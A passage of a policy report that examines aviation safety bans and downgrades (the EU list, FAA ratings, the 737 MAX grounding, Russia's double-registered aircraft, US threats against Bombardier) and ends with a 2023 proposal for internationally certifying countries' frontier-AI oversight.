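The Commission's hearings and published reasons are a good answer to the charge of opacity for countries whose cases are on the agenda, but a poor one for those left waiting. The December 2025 regulation has 13 paragraphs on Kyrgyzstan and none on Nepal, although it kept 20 named Nepali airlines on the list. The Commission sent its 2023 findings to the Civil Aviation Authority of Nepal (CAAN) in a separate note, and their wording became public because the Kathmandu Post obtained a copy. Nepali voters and airlines could put more pressure on CAAN if the Commission regularly published what the authority still had to do.

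The complaint about stigma is strongest for companies that would never fly to Europe. The same regulation names a Tanzanian skydiving company, several balloon safari operators and at least seven Nepali helicopter companies. The Commission argues that European tourists use these companies abroad and rely on the same weak authority to supervise them. That is a fair reason for a warning, but the Commission has not examined most of these companies individually, and a tourist who sees a company on a list of banned airlines will probably assume that it has.

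Critics who call the list protectionist point out that more than half of the listed airlines are African and none is from the EU. When an African airline cannot fly to Europe, European airlines may pick up its passengers, so they can benefit from the ban even if nobody intended it. The Commission replies that it applies international safety standards and consults experts from every member state. It also cites Europeans' trust in the list, but this hardly answers the complaint, since the pollsters did not ask anyone in the banned countries.

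The evidence of a protectionist motive is weak. Onlinekhabar reports that some people in Nepal suspect the use of Chinese-made aircraft has influenced the EU, but the EU's stated objections concern Nepal's civil aviation authority, CAAN. According to Basnet, the ban has also discouraged European airlines from expanding in Nepal. A protectionist EU would be most inclined to ban airlines that compete with European ones on busy routes, but in the cases from 2007 to 2015 it tended to be less willing to ban such airlines.

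## Doubts about large powers: the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and Russia in 2022

Most countries that have spent years under an EU ban are small or poor and could not retaliate. The United States and Russia are harder to pressure. In 2019, foreign regulators lost confidence in the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2022, Russia put hundreds of foreign-owned airliners on its own register to avoid returning them. The regulators got much of what they wanted from Boeing, which needed foreign buyers, but very little from Russia.

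### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The MAX dispute concerned the approval of an aircraft type. Nobody gave the United States a rating like Category 2, and the EU put no American airline on its list. The authority in the manufacturer's home country issues an airliner's type certificate, and other authorities then "validate" it before their own airlines can fly the aircraft. Until 2019, these other authorities mostly trusted the FAA's work on American designs and closely examined only selected points.

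On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A Lion Air MAX had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. In both cases, false readings from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

China grounded its airlines' MAXs on 11 March. Singapore, Australia and Britain followed on 12 March, and that evening EASA grounded the aircraft across the EU, including those of foreign airlines. The FAA said the same day that it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada acted on the morning of 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights that crashed had behaved alike. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon, citing similar data and new evidence from the crash site.

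The FAA, which knew the design best, was therefore among the last authorities to act. After the Lion Air crash, its own analysts had estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software.

Two inquiries examined how the FAA had approved the design. American law lets the agency delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, whom the manufacturer still pays. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without fully updating the documents it gave the FAA. The agency's engineers did not understand the system well enough to judge it, and the panel saw signs that Boeing put undue pressure on the employees who did the FAA's checks. In September 2020, the House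 Transportation Committee added that some of these employees had known about problems and not told the agency, and that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

Delegating checks to manufacturers can be reasonable, since no authority can employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. EASA also relies on approved manufacturers. But delegation works only if the authority can tell which parts it needs to check itself, and Boeing had not told the FAA enough about MCAS for the agency to make that judgement.

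EASA set four conditions in 2019 for letting the MAX fly again. It had to approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating to the FAA, and carry out its own, broader review of the design. Investigators had to understand both accidents well enough, and crews had to be properly trained. EASA's pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020.

The FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020, and EASA waited until 27 January 2021. EASA's terms also differed slightly, allowing pilots to disconnect a false stall warning that might distract them and temporarily barring autopilot use in certain high-precision approaches. China approved the modified aircraft only in December 2021, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

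For ten weeks, an American-registered MAX had valid American papers but could not fly to Europe. This reversed the roles of 1979, when the FAA kept out European DC-10s that their home authorities had cleared. The reasoning in *British Caledonian* would have required EASA to show that the FAA had fallen below ICAO's minimum standards. No airline seems to have sued, probably because the pandemic had already sharply reduced transatlantic traffic. EASA had a stronger legal position on European-registered aircraft, because Article 33 does not oblige an authority to approve a foreign design for its own register.

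Foreign authorities became less willing to rely on the FAA's judgement. EASA said that it would examine the safety-critical parts of American designs more closely, including those of Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X. Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated work in December 2020. The extra scrutiny by foreign authorities probably makes them less likely to repeat another authority's mistake, but it takes time and money and gives each authority more opportunities to delay another country's products.

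The consequences for the United States were still mild. If a small country's aviation authority had left key checks to a company, misunderstood the results and overruled its own experts, foreign regulators might well have doubted all of that country's airlines. American airlines lost the use of one model but could fly all their other aircraft to Europe and China. Some of this difference is justified, because IASA and the EU list cover the supervision of airlines, not factories. The rest is probably because nothing could realistically replace the FAA, given how many of the world's airliners Boeing builds.

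### How Russia broke the chain of responsibility

Before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia leased much of its airline fleet from abroad. ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) reproduces evidence from 19 governments that Irish leasing companies alone owned 515 of the aircraft, worth about $10 billion. These aircraft were registered in Ireland and Bermuda, a British territory.

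Registration matters because the Chicago Convention makes the state of registry responsible for an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. If a manufacturer discovers that a part of the wing can crack, for example, the state of registry has to make sure that the airline inspects the part, and has to ground the aircraft if the airline does not. Article 18 says that an aircraft cannot be validly registered in more than one state, so it should always be clear which state is responsible.

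EU sanctions adopted on 28 February obliged Russian airlines to return more than 500 leased aircraft, according to Agence Europe. Bermuda began suspending the aircraft's certificates of airworthiness within days. Russia kept the aircraft and allowed airlines to re-register them from 14 March. A decree of 19 March set out how airlines could do this without proof that the original register had released the aircraft. The decree applied to lessors from countries Russia considered "unfriendly".

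Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told the upper house of parliament on 22 March that almost 800 aircraft had already moved to the Russian register, though AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners* gives a figure of about 450. Savelyev said that if Russia gave the aircraft back, it "would remain without aviation". Ireland and Bermuda refused to deregister the aircraft unless the owners asked them to.

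Each of these aircraft now had two registrations and no authority able to supervise it properly. Bermuda had the legal duty to do so, but its inspectors could not go to Moscow to examine an engine. Russian inspectors had access to the aircraft, but their certificates had no standing under the Convention. Savelyev said the aircraft could not get maintenance in the West because Russia had appropriated foreign property.

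Some of the aircraft kept flying abroad. An Aeroflot Airbus flew from Cairo to Moscow on 3 March, the day after Bermuda suspended its certificate. Ural Airlines was flying others to Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan in April and May. These flights do not prove that the aircraft were in bad condition, since suspending a certificate does not immediately make an airliner dangerous. The risk grows over the following months, as parts wear out and nobody with recognised authority checks the replacements.

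### What the safety measures added to the sanctions

The EU closed its airspace to Russian aircraft on 27 February, and the United States closed its own before acting on Russia's rating. The later safety measures therefore stopped almost no flights to either market.

| Measure | What sanctions had already done | What the measure added |
|---|---|---|
| EU Air Safety List: 21 Russian airlines in April 2022, and I Fly in June | Closed EU airspace to all Russian aircraft | A separate safety test before the airlines can return, and a warning to passengers elsewhere |
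| FAA Category 2, 21 April 2022 | Closed US airspace to Russian aircraft | A bar on new routes and on American airlines' codes that does not depend on the sanctions |
| ICAO significant safety concern, 15 June 2022 | Nothing, as ICAO had imposed no sanctions | A formal warning to every member state, including those still admitting Russian airlines |

The FAA (2022) acknowledged that no airline was operating scheduled flights between the United States and Russia. Delta had already ended its code-share with Aeroflot, as ch-aviation noted. In September 2022, however, the American embassy in Armenia cited Russia's downgrade when it urged US citizens there to avoid Russian airlines, according to Report.az's *US calls on its citizens in Armenia to avoid Russia air carriers* (2022).

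The safety restrictions may matter more once sanctions end. Governments can lift sanctions as part of a political settlement, perhaps overnight, but the listed airlines would still have to satisfy the Commission that they had corrected the problem, and Russia would still have to satisfy the FAA. This prevents diplomats from bargaining away safety in the settlement, though Russia may then see the remaining restrictions as disguised sanctions.

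The EU's transport commissioner, Adina Vălean, denied that the listing was a sanction. "We do not mix safety with politics," she said, according to EU Neighbours East. The European Commission (2022) said it listed the airlines because they had knowingly allowed flights without valid certificates of airworthiness. That reason fits the list's criteria whatever the political background.

ICAO's warning could reach the countries where Russian airlines still flew. On 18 March, ICAO gave member states details of the aircraft with suspended certificates and reminded them to check foreign airlines. On 28 March, it asked Russia how Russia made sure that other registers had released the aircraft. It received no evidence that they had, and issued the safety concern in June. The ICAO Council then found that Russia had infringed five articles of the Convention, one of them by violating Ukraine's airspace.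 It referred the matter to the Assembly of all member states, which adopted a resolution on it.

China had not joined the Western sanctions, but it stopped admitting the re-registered aircraft. According to ch-aviation, I Fly had used two of them to carry freight to Zhengzhou until late May and then had to park them. China's decision came before ICAO's formal warning, though ICAO's message in March may have contributed to it. AVweb thought China's ban was probably why Russia asked Bermuda to release the aircraft. If so, a restriction by a friendly country got Russia to try to fix the double registration, which the closure of Western airspace had not done.

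### Russia's complaint, and its record since

Russia says that the safety concern was politically motivated. In its paper for the 2025 ICAO Assembly, *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)*, Russia pointed out that ICAO had reached its verdict without visiting the country. At its last full audit, in 2014 and 2015, Russia had scored 80.69 per cent, and the auditors had found no significant safety concern. Russia also objected that the public warning covers airworthiness in the country as a whole, although thousands of Russian aircraft have only one registration.

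The last objection is reasonable, because ICAO's standard wording does not tell a traveller that the problem concerns particular aircraft. The complaint that inspectors did not visit Russia is weaker, because they did not need to go there to learn that an aircraft was on two registers. An audit from seven years before the decree could not have shown this double registration.

Russia also has a point that Western sanctions started the problem. They ended the leases and cut off maintenance, and without them Russia would have had no reason to re-register the aircraft. But it could have returned the planes and accepted a much smaller airline industry. It chose to keep flying them, breaking a rule that protects passengers and the countries under the flight path, who need to know that someone is responsible for each aircraft.

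Evidence on how safe Russian flying has been since then is thin. Russia's paper reports an average of 1.6 accidents per million departures of transport aircraft in 2020 to 2024, against 2.0 for ICAO's members. The figure is Russia's own, and two of the five years came before the invasion. If Russian airlines make about a million departures a year, it amounts to:

1.6 × 5 = 8 accidents in five years

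Two more would have brought Russia level with the world average, and three more would have put it above. Five days before the date on the paper, an Angara Airlines aircraft crashed in the Russian Far East, killing all 48 people on board. It was a Soviet-built Antonov almost 50 years old, so the crash is weak evidence about the leased Western jets. Slowly worsening maintenance might not show up in accident figures for years, if ever.

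The shortage of aircraft and parts is easier to see. Russian airlines rely on indirect imports to keep more than 700 jets flying, according to ch-aviation. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reported that Russia asked Vietnam for aircraft in October 2026. A month later, Russia was planning a fee on air tickets to support its struggling aircraft manufacturers, according to Euronews' *Russia plans ticket fee to bankroll struggling aircraft industry* (2026).

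Russia has not reversed the policy that broke the rules. Some owners have settled the dispute over their aircraft by accepting payment from Russian insurers. For the remaining aircraft, the transport ministry proposed in November 2026 to extend the special regime until the end of 2028, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026). Russia also does not seem to be trying to get its airlines off the EU list. When the European Commission reviewed the list in December 2025, it named 12 countries that it was consulting or whose safety it had discussed with the Air Safety Committee, and Russia was not one of them.

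Diplomatic pressure has had mixed results. Russia lost its seat on the ICAO Council in 2022. At the 2025 Assembly, it asked members to rescind the 2022 resolution and failed to win support for easing the sanctions. But it got 87 votes for a Council seat, six short of the number it needed, according to GDN Online's *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*. Many governments were evidently willing to give a leading role in aviation to a country with an unresolved safety warning.

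### Certification as a threat in a trade dispute

The safety finding against Russia at least concerned a real problem, whereas the American government barely claimed to have found a fault when it threatened action against Canadian aircraft in 2026.

At the end of January, President Trump wrote on social media that the United States was "hereby decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express business jets and all other aircraft made in Canada. He said this was because Canada had refused to certify four jets from Gulfstream, an American rival of Bombardier. Fortune (2026) reported that he also threatened a 50 per cent tariff on Canadian aircraft. Taken literally, the post would have grounded more than 5,400 aircraft on the American register, including airliners and helicopters. But ch-aviation pointed out that the president had no direct legal mandate to decertify aircraft, which is the FAA's job.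 The FAA does not appear to have withdrawn any certificates.

Canada approved all four Gulfstreams within a month. It certified the G500 and G600 on 15 February, according to Morrison (2026), and the newer G700 and G800 on 23 February. The FAA had approved the two newer jets only conditionally, the G700 in 2024 and the G800 in April 2025. Gulfstream has until the end of 2026 to prove that they work properly when ice may form in the fuel system, according to Newsday (2026), so Canada accepted them before Gulfstream had proved this.

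It is hard to say whether the threat changed the decision. Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, said before the approvals that he did not interfere in certification. Afterwards, he denied that pressure had driven them, saying "There were applications in", according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 Jets, Closing Aviation Dispute With Washington*. Transport Canada had approved special technical conditions for the G500 and G600 on 10 December, according to Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification* (2026), so work on those two was clearly under way before the threat. The case that the threat made no difference is weaker for the G700 and G800. Canada may have decided that an interim American approval was good enough, as EASA had apparently done for the G800, but the timing makes it hard to believe that the threat played no part.

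The threats returned when trade talks collapsed in August. On 25 August, Trump claimed that Canada had held back Gulfstream's jets for ten years to protect Bombardier. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, disputed this in BNN Bloomberg's *Fact check* (2026), attributing the delays to Transport Canada's rigorous process. On 7 September, Trump wrote that Bombardier could no longer sell in the United States because its products "aren't good enough". He wanted the company to build its aircraft there, according to CBS News' *Bombardier caught in the crossfire of escalating U.S.-Canada trade feud* (2026).

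Trump dropped his threat in October. He said he had learned that Bombardier had workers in Kansas, where it employs 1,500 people and where a Republican senator faced a difficult election. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026) reports that the government had taken no action against the company. No new evidence about the aircraft's safety had emerged between the threat and its withdrawal.

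The law offers some protection against this. An official who withdrew a Bombardier's American certificate would need a safety reason that could survive in court. For aircraft on the Canadian register, *British Caledonian* suggests that the FAA would have to find that Canada had failed to observe ICAO's minimum standards. A president could still make a threat that would be hard to carry out, and a smaller country may give way rather than wait for a court to rule.

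Gradek told reporters in February that withdrawing certification for trade reasons would be unprecedented. Even without that step, the threats damaged trust in both authorities' safety findings. Washington can now call it retaliation if Transport Canada finds a genuine fault in a Gulfstream, and Canadians will have good reason to ask whether the White House wanted the FAA to find a fault in a Bombardier.

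## Whether downgrades and bans make flying safer

A downgrade or ban might change the quality of a country's oversight, the number of accidents its airlines have, or the number of passengers who fly on unsafe airlines. One can change without the others. A new aviation law can raise a country's audit score years before it prevents a crash, and a ban can keep Europeans off an unsafe airline without making the airline safer. Most of the evidence concerns oversight, and much less concerns accidents.

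### The FAA's two percentages

In its 2022 policy statement in the Federal Register, the FAA said that two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed had deficiencies in their oversight, but that 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022. It called this "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness".

The comparison is weak even as a measure of oversight, because the two figures describe different sets of countries. The FAA removes inactive countries from its list. Suppose it rates 100 countries, 20 of them in Category 2, and then removes ten of those 20. The share in Category 1 changes like this:

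before: 80 ÷ 100 = 80 per cent

after: 80 ÷ 90 ≈ 89 per cent

The share rises by nine points even though no country has reformed. Category 2 countries are also more likely to become inactive, because their airlines can't start flights to the United States. Ghana may be an example. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) lists it as still in Category 2, where it had been since 2008, but it isn't on the FAA's list of April 2025. Category 1 countries such as Indonesia drop off the list too, so the published percentages don't show how large the distortion is.

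New entrants can also raise the pass rate, because a government that expects to fail has good reason to prepare before its airlines apply to fly to the United States.

The two percentages may not even measure the same thing. The first is based on whether the FAA found deficiencies in an authority, while the second is based on final ratings, which countries receive after a chance to correct their faults. Thailand, which closed 36 findings before it regained Category 1, would count as deficient in the first figure and as a success in the second. A fairer test would follow all the authorities the FAA assessed in the early 1990s, including those it later removed.

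The European Commission has made stronger claims. Werfelman (2010), in *Checking the List*, describes a Commission report that called the EU list "a success story from every angle" and recommended building it into a wider international system. The Commission's *10 years of EU Air Safety List* describes it as "an incredibly effective tool". Both assessments come from the institution that runs the list. Country-wide bans covered 15 countries in November 2009 and 16 in June 2026. Some countries left the list and others joined, so these figures don't prove that it failed, but they hardly suggest that the problem is disappearing.

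### Audit scores and accidents

If bans prevent accidents by improving oversight, countries with better oversight should have fewer accidents. *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) found that states with higher compliance with ICAO standards had lower fatality rates in commercial aviation. The result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its airline industry.

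Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, again found a relationship. They used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts such as deaths, where many countries have none and a few have many. Fatality rates were also associated with GDP and population. ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) likewise reports that audit scores correlate with accident rates, but does not say how strongly. It also shows that states with more traffic tend to score higher.

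These comparisons make it plausible that oversight saves lives, but they don't show how much safer a particular country would become if its score rose. A government that runs a competent aviation authority probably also maintains its runways and weather stations, which would reduce accidents even if its inspectors did nothing. Adjusting for GDP only partly corrects for this.

The studies also don't examine whether foreign pressure raises compliance, which is the step that matters most for IASA and the EU list. ICAO's regional audit scores give a rough indication. The average score across the eight critical elements rose from 43.7 per cent in 2014 to 62.6 per cent in 2024 in western and central Africa, and from 41.8 to 60.8 per cent in eastern and southern Africa. Most of the countries under country-wide EU bans are in these two regions. In North America, Central America and the Caribbean,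 where airlines presumably depend most on the American market, the average fell from 66.9 to 66.3 per cent.

The African figures do not reliably show that the EU list succeeded, nor the American ones that IASA failed. The regional averages mix banned countries with others that were never banned, and countries that start with very low scores have more room to improve. It would be more useful to compare banned African countries with unbanned neighbours that had similar scores in 2014.

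No known study tracks accident rates before and after a downgrade or listing and compares them with rates in similar countries. The evidence for an effect on accidents therefore combines separate observations that some governments improved their oversight under pressure and that countries with better oversight tend to have fewer deaths.

### What else could explain an improvement

Flying was becoming safer even without downgrades and bans. ICAO plots the number of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024 against a projection of how many there would have been if the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. Actual accidents fell well below the projection, but the projection assumes no progress after 1999, so the gap includes every later improvement in aircraft, navigation and training. ICAO credits technology and other safety measures as well as its audits. An Indonesian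 airline that replaced its old Boeings with new ones would probably have had fewer accidents with or without a ban.

Many of the countries facing downgrades or bans were also getting help. ICAO's 2011 report describes regional programmes that trained inspectors, wrote common regulations and helped authorities correct their faults. The South Asian programme, which began in 1998, included Nepal and Pakistan. Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines belonged to another from 2001. Each of these two programmes had a budget of about $400,000 a year, and their donors included the FAA, EASA, Airbus and Boeing. Kyrgyzstan and Armenia belonged to a third, which had about $100,000 a year. A before-and-after comparison would count any benefit from the training as an effect of the ban, although these sums are too small to explain a national reform by themselves.

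Regulators also tend to act after a bad run of accidents, and a bad run usually ends by itself. If 50 equally safe countries each had an accident every two years on average, four or five of them would have two or more accidents in a given year by chance alone. If the EU then banned those four or five, their average would fall by at least 75 per cent, to half an accident each in the following year, even if the ban changed nothing.

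Accident rates can change sharply within a few years. In 2010, Oceania had five accidents in about a million scheduled flights, a rate of 4.8 per million. By 2012 its rate was 0.0, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. ICAO's *2012 Safety Report* (2012) does not treat a large fall in worldwide deaths in 2011 as a trend, because the number varies so much from year to year. A single country has far fewer flights than Oceania, so its accident rate is even less reliable.

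Downgraded countries also differ from the rest in ways that are hard to adjust for, because the FAA reassesses some of them in response to known safety problems. If they later have more accidents than other countries, this could mean that the FAA correctly identified the dangerous ones.

Missing records also make the effect hard to measure. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines accident data from many countries, cites an ICAO Assembly paper reporting that only 57 per cent of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report, partly because some states lacked the capacity to investigate. Minor incidents are even harder to count because pilots may fear blame if they report them. An authority that starts to do its job properly may therefore record more incidents, which could make its country look more dangerous even though safety is improving.

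### Traffic and tourism

Researchers have studied the economic effects more directly than the safety effects. Lost traffic matters because the threat of it gives a downgrade its force, though it is not itself a safety benefit.

Sarmidi and colleagues compared six countries that the FAA had downgraded (Ghana, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines and Thailand) with 12 others, using annual data from 1994 to 2018. They estimated that a downgrade reduced air passenger numbers by 22.7 per cent, but the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Their reported standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 42 per cent to a rise of about 3 per cent.

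The estimate has other weaknesses. The published equation adjusts for world GDP, prices and exchange rates, but has no separate terms for each country or year. Some of the ordinary difference between, for example, Ghana's traffic and China's may therefore be counted as an effect of the downgrade. The paper also dates the Philippine downgrade from December 2008 to March 2011, whereas a more detailed study of the Philippines gives January 2008 to April 2014. Finally, 22.7 per cent seems too large an effect for such a narrow measure, especially as Thailand had no American flights to lose.

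Sarmidi and colleagues then used their estimate to predict that Malaysia's 2019 downgrade would reduce GDP by 722.5 million ringgit, or 0.06 per cent of the 2015 total, and imports by 290.2 million ringgit. These figures depend on the doubtful estimate for passengers, so they are weak evidence of an effect on trade.

*The impact of government failure on tourism in the Philippines* (Manuela and de Vera, 2015) uses monthly data from 2000 to 2012 to estimate the effects of the American downgrade and of the EU ban that followed in 2010. In the first year, the downgrade reduced tourist spending by $28.28 million a month and the ban by $13.68 million a month. Over the year, that is about $339 million and $164 million, or nearly 14 and 7 per cent of annual tourism receipts.

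Visitor numbers did not fall. In the model, both measures are associated with more arrivals, perhaps because many visitors were Filipinos with foreign passports who came to see their families regardless of the FAA's judgement. In the first year of the ban, however, the average stay was more than 1.2 nights shorter. The results are hard to trust in detail, since the study has no comparison country and the first year of the downgrade, 2008, was also the year of the financial crisis. The study does adjust for economic growth in rich countries and for international shocks. But in its model the EU ban also increases tourist spending in the long run, so the estimates likely reflect something other than the ban.

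### Where the passengers go

The effect on exposure is easier to establish, at least for flights to Europe. If the EU bans an airline that flies to Paris, its passengers must take another airline, which is usually safer, or stay at home. This protects them from the first day, even without any reform.

In many cases, though, there were no such passengers to protect. When the EU banned Philippine airlines, none had flown there since 1999, according to eTurboNews, but European tour groups still cancelled trips, most of which included a domestic flight from Manila. Manuela and de Vera suggest that the visitors who came may have stayed for less time because they left out destinations that required a local airline. If so, the ban reduced tourists' use of local airlines on flights it did not legally cover. Some tourists may have flown straight to another Philippine city on a foreign airline, and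 others may have taken a bus or a ferry, which could be more dangerous than the flight.

An airline that loses its European routes can move the aircraft to domestic ones, where local people have fewer alternatives, so the ban may shift some of the risk from Europeans to people in the airline's home country. The ban may also leave the airline with less money for maintenance.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. An airline carries a million passengers a year, 50,000 of them to Europe. The EU bans it, and those 50,000 switch to airlines that are five times as safe. Measured in units of one passenger's risk on the banned airline, the benefit is:

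50,000 × (1 − 1/5) = 40,000

The other 950,000 passengers keep flying with the airline. If lost revenue makes their flights just over 4 per cent more dangerous, the benefit disappears, because 40,000 ÷ 950,000 ≈ 4.2 per cent. If the ban instead leads the authority to make reforms that make those flights 20 per cent safer, the reforms prevent almost five times as much harm as keeping Europeans off the airline does. A ban can therefore protect Europeans while barely changing overall safety, or even reducing it.

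### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would have to cover many countries. A country with 100,000 flights a year and an accident rate of 4 per million, the world average in 2010, would have an average of two accidents in five years. If a downgrade halved the accident rate, it would have an average of one. But a country that had not improved would still have one accident or none in about 41 per cent of five-year periods, so one country's record would prove very little. Across 40 such countries, halving the rate would reduce the total from about 80 accidents to 40, a drop that would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

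Researchers could match each downgraded or banned country with unpenalised countries that had similar ICAO scores, income, traffic and recent accidents. They would follow all of these countries, including any that the FAA later dropped from its list, for at least five years before and after the decision. They would also need to control for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year, and to record when each country received technical help or bought newer aircraft.

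A study of downgrades and bans should measure their effects on oversight, accidents and exposure separately. The best measure of oversight would be ICAO's scores for inspecting airlines and resolving safety problems, not its overall score. Researchers should concentrate on fatal accidents, which are harder to hide, and include those on domestic flights. To measure exposure, they would need passenger numbers for each airline and route, to see whether travellers moved to safer airlines or banned aircraft moved to other routes.

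Even careful matching might miss whatever made the FAA suspicious of one country and not another. The agency cannot reassess every country at once, so it could address this problem by visiting the riskiest countries first and the rest in random order. Among the randomly ordered countries, comparing those visited early with those visited late would show whether an assessment improves oversight. It would not isolate the effect of a downgrade, because most of these countries would pass.

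To estimate the effect of a downgrade on safety, researchers could compare countries that narrowly failed with those that narrowly passed. Because one failed element is enough for Category 2, some pairs of countries with different ratings must have had similar oversight. The comparison could still be biased, because a government that closes its last finding just before the deadline may be more determined than one that does not. The FAA would also have to give researchers its unpublished findings, including those for countries that passed.

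## A 2023 proposal to certify countries' AI oversight

The FAA and the EU use access to their markets to make other countries supervise airlines properly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for artificial intelligence. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries instead of companies, and participating countries would refuse AI products from countries without a certificate. Most of the paper's twelve authors worked at universities or research institutes, and two worked for Microsoft.

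The proposal is based on the argument that national rules are not enough because harm from AI crosses borders. A criminal in one country could use a model trained in a second to attack a hospital's computers in a third, whose government has no power over the company that trained the model. Governments may also keep their rules lax to attract AI companies. The proposal focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It excludes systems governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, because its authors expected agreement on those to take much longer.

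### What the organisation would certify

The IAIO would first develop minimum standards with national regulators and companies. Its assessors would then check whether each country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. The paper compares these checks to those of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering and judges countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws.

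As an example of what the standards might require, the authors sketch three kinds of licence:

| What needs a licence | Illustrative threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10²⁴ computing operations in training | The company tells the regulator in advance about its data, methods and hardware. The company or outside experts evaluate the risks |
| A company that trains large models | No figure given | It shows that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules before |
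| A data centre | More than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | It accounts for the chips it buys, serves only licensed companies and projects, and reports customers who train frontier models |

The licences would reinforce one another, because a company that wanted to train a large model in secret would also need a data centre operator willing to risk the centre's licence.

Many countries could not afford such a regulator, so the IAIO would offer to inspect companies on a government's behalf, while the government kept the power to punish them. This could help a country like Suriname, which has struggled to fund its aviation authority. But countries that share a regulator can still fail an assessment, and the six Caribbean countries with a joint aviation authority are in Category 2.

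Countries with leading AI companies may worry more that foreign inspectors would learn their secrets. Under the proposal, each country's regulators would oversee its companies and the IAIO would examine only the regulators, so the IAIO would depend heavily on what each government chose to show it. European officials can inspect a foreign airline's aircraft when it lands in Paris. The IAIO could similarly test a model already on sale, but it could not easily find out how the company had trained or secured it.

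The authors leave open whether the IAIO should be part of the United Nations, and think countries could set it up without a treaty. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for those most advanced in nuclear technology.

### How the thresholds look in 2026

The training threshold was already low when the proposal came out. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 20 times the threshold, according to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield thought that training runs could grow another 10,000-fold by 2030. Steady growth at that pace from 2023 would give, for a leading model in 2026:

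2 × 10²⁵ × 10,000^(3/7) ≈ 10²⁷ operations

This projection is a thousand times the threshold. Even if it were ten times too high, the leading models would still be far above 10²⁴.

A data centre with 1,000 chips is also tiny compared with the largest ones. Belfield cites a 960-megawatt Amazon campus. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, that campus could power about 640,000 chips.

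Trager and colleagues offered both numbers only as examples and expected the training threshold to change over time. It might need to fall, because better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with fewer operations, or rise, because a threshold of 10²⁴ already covers many models nowhere near the frontier. Either way, countries would have to keep amending their rules to stay certified. Mexico may have lost its Category 1 rating in 2021 partly because its aviation law had fallen behind ICAO's standards, and AI standards would probably change much faster than aviation standards.

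### From a certificate to a trade ban

The IAIO could not punish anyone. Participating countries would enforce its certification decisions through their own trade laws, starting with imports. They would admit an AI product only if every country in its supply chain was certified. For example, a Canadian hospital could not buy a Japanese medical scanner whose software included a model trained in an uncertified country, even if Japan and Canada were both certified. The FAA similarly limits code-shares with airlines from Category 2 countries.

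The import ban would be hard to police, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. An airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, but people can use a foreign model over the internet. A model that anyone can download has no seller to exclude. A customs officer also cannot tell by looking at a scanner where its software was trained. Officials would need records that follow a model from one company to the next, like those timber companies keep to prove their wood comes from well-managed forests.

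Participating countries could also refuse to export specialised chips, and perhaps finished models, to uncertified countries. This could influence governments that an import ban would not, because a country that sells no AI products has no exports to lose, just as Nepal had no flights to Europe to lose, but may still want chips. The reward for reform would be uncertain, however. Under the proposal, certification is necessary but not sufficient for receiving these exports, so a rival of the United States could pass every test and still get no chips.

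### Making enforcement a condition

In the basic version of the plan, each country chooses whether to adopt the trade restrictions. In *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, Harack (2024) contrasts this with a stronger version, in which a country must write the restrictions into its own law to be certified. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack make the import ban one of the standards for certification and the chip export ban a possible second one.

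Enforcing an international agreement usually hurts the country that does it. If one country stops buying from a rule-breaker, its own companies lose a supplier while every other country shares the benefit, so each government would rather leave enforcement to others. In the stronger version of the proposal, every certified country already has the trade ban in its law. A government that wanted to resume the trade would have to repeal the ban and lose its certificate, or persuade other members to change the standard. The coordination normally needed to enforce an agreement would instead be needed to avoid enforcing it.

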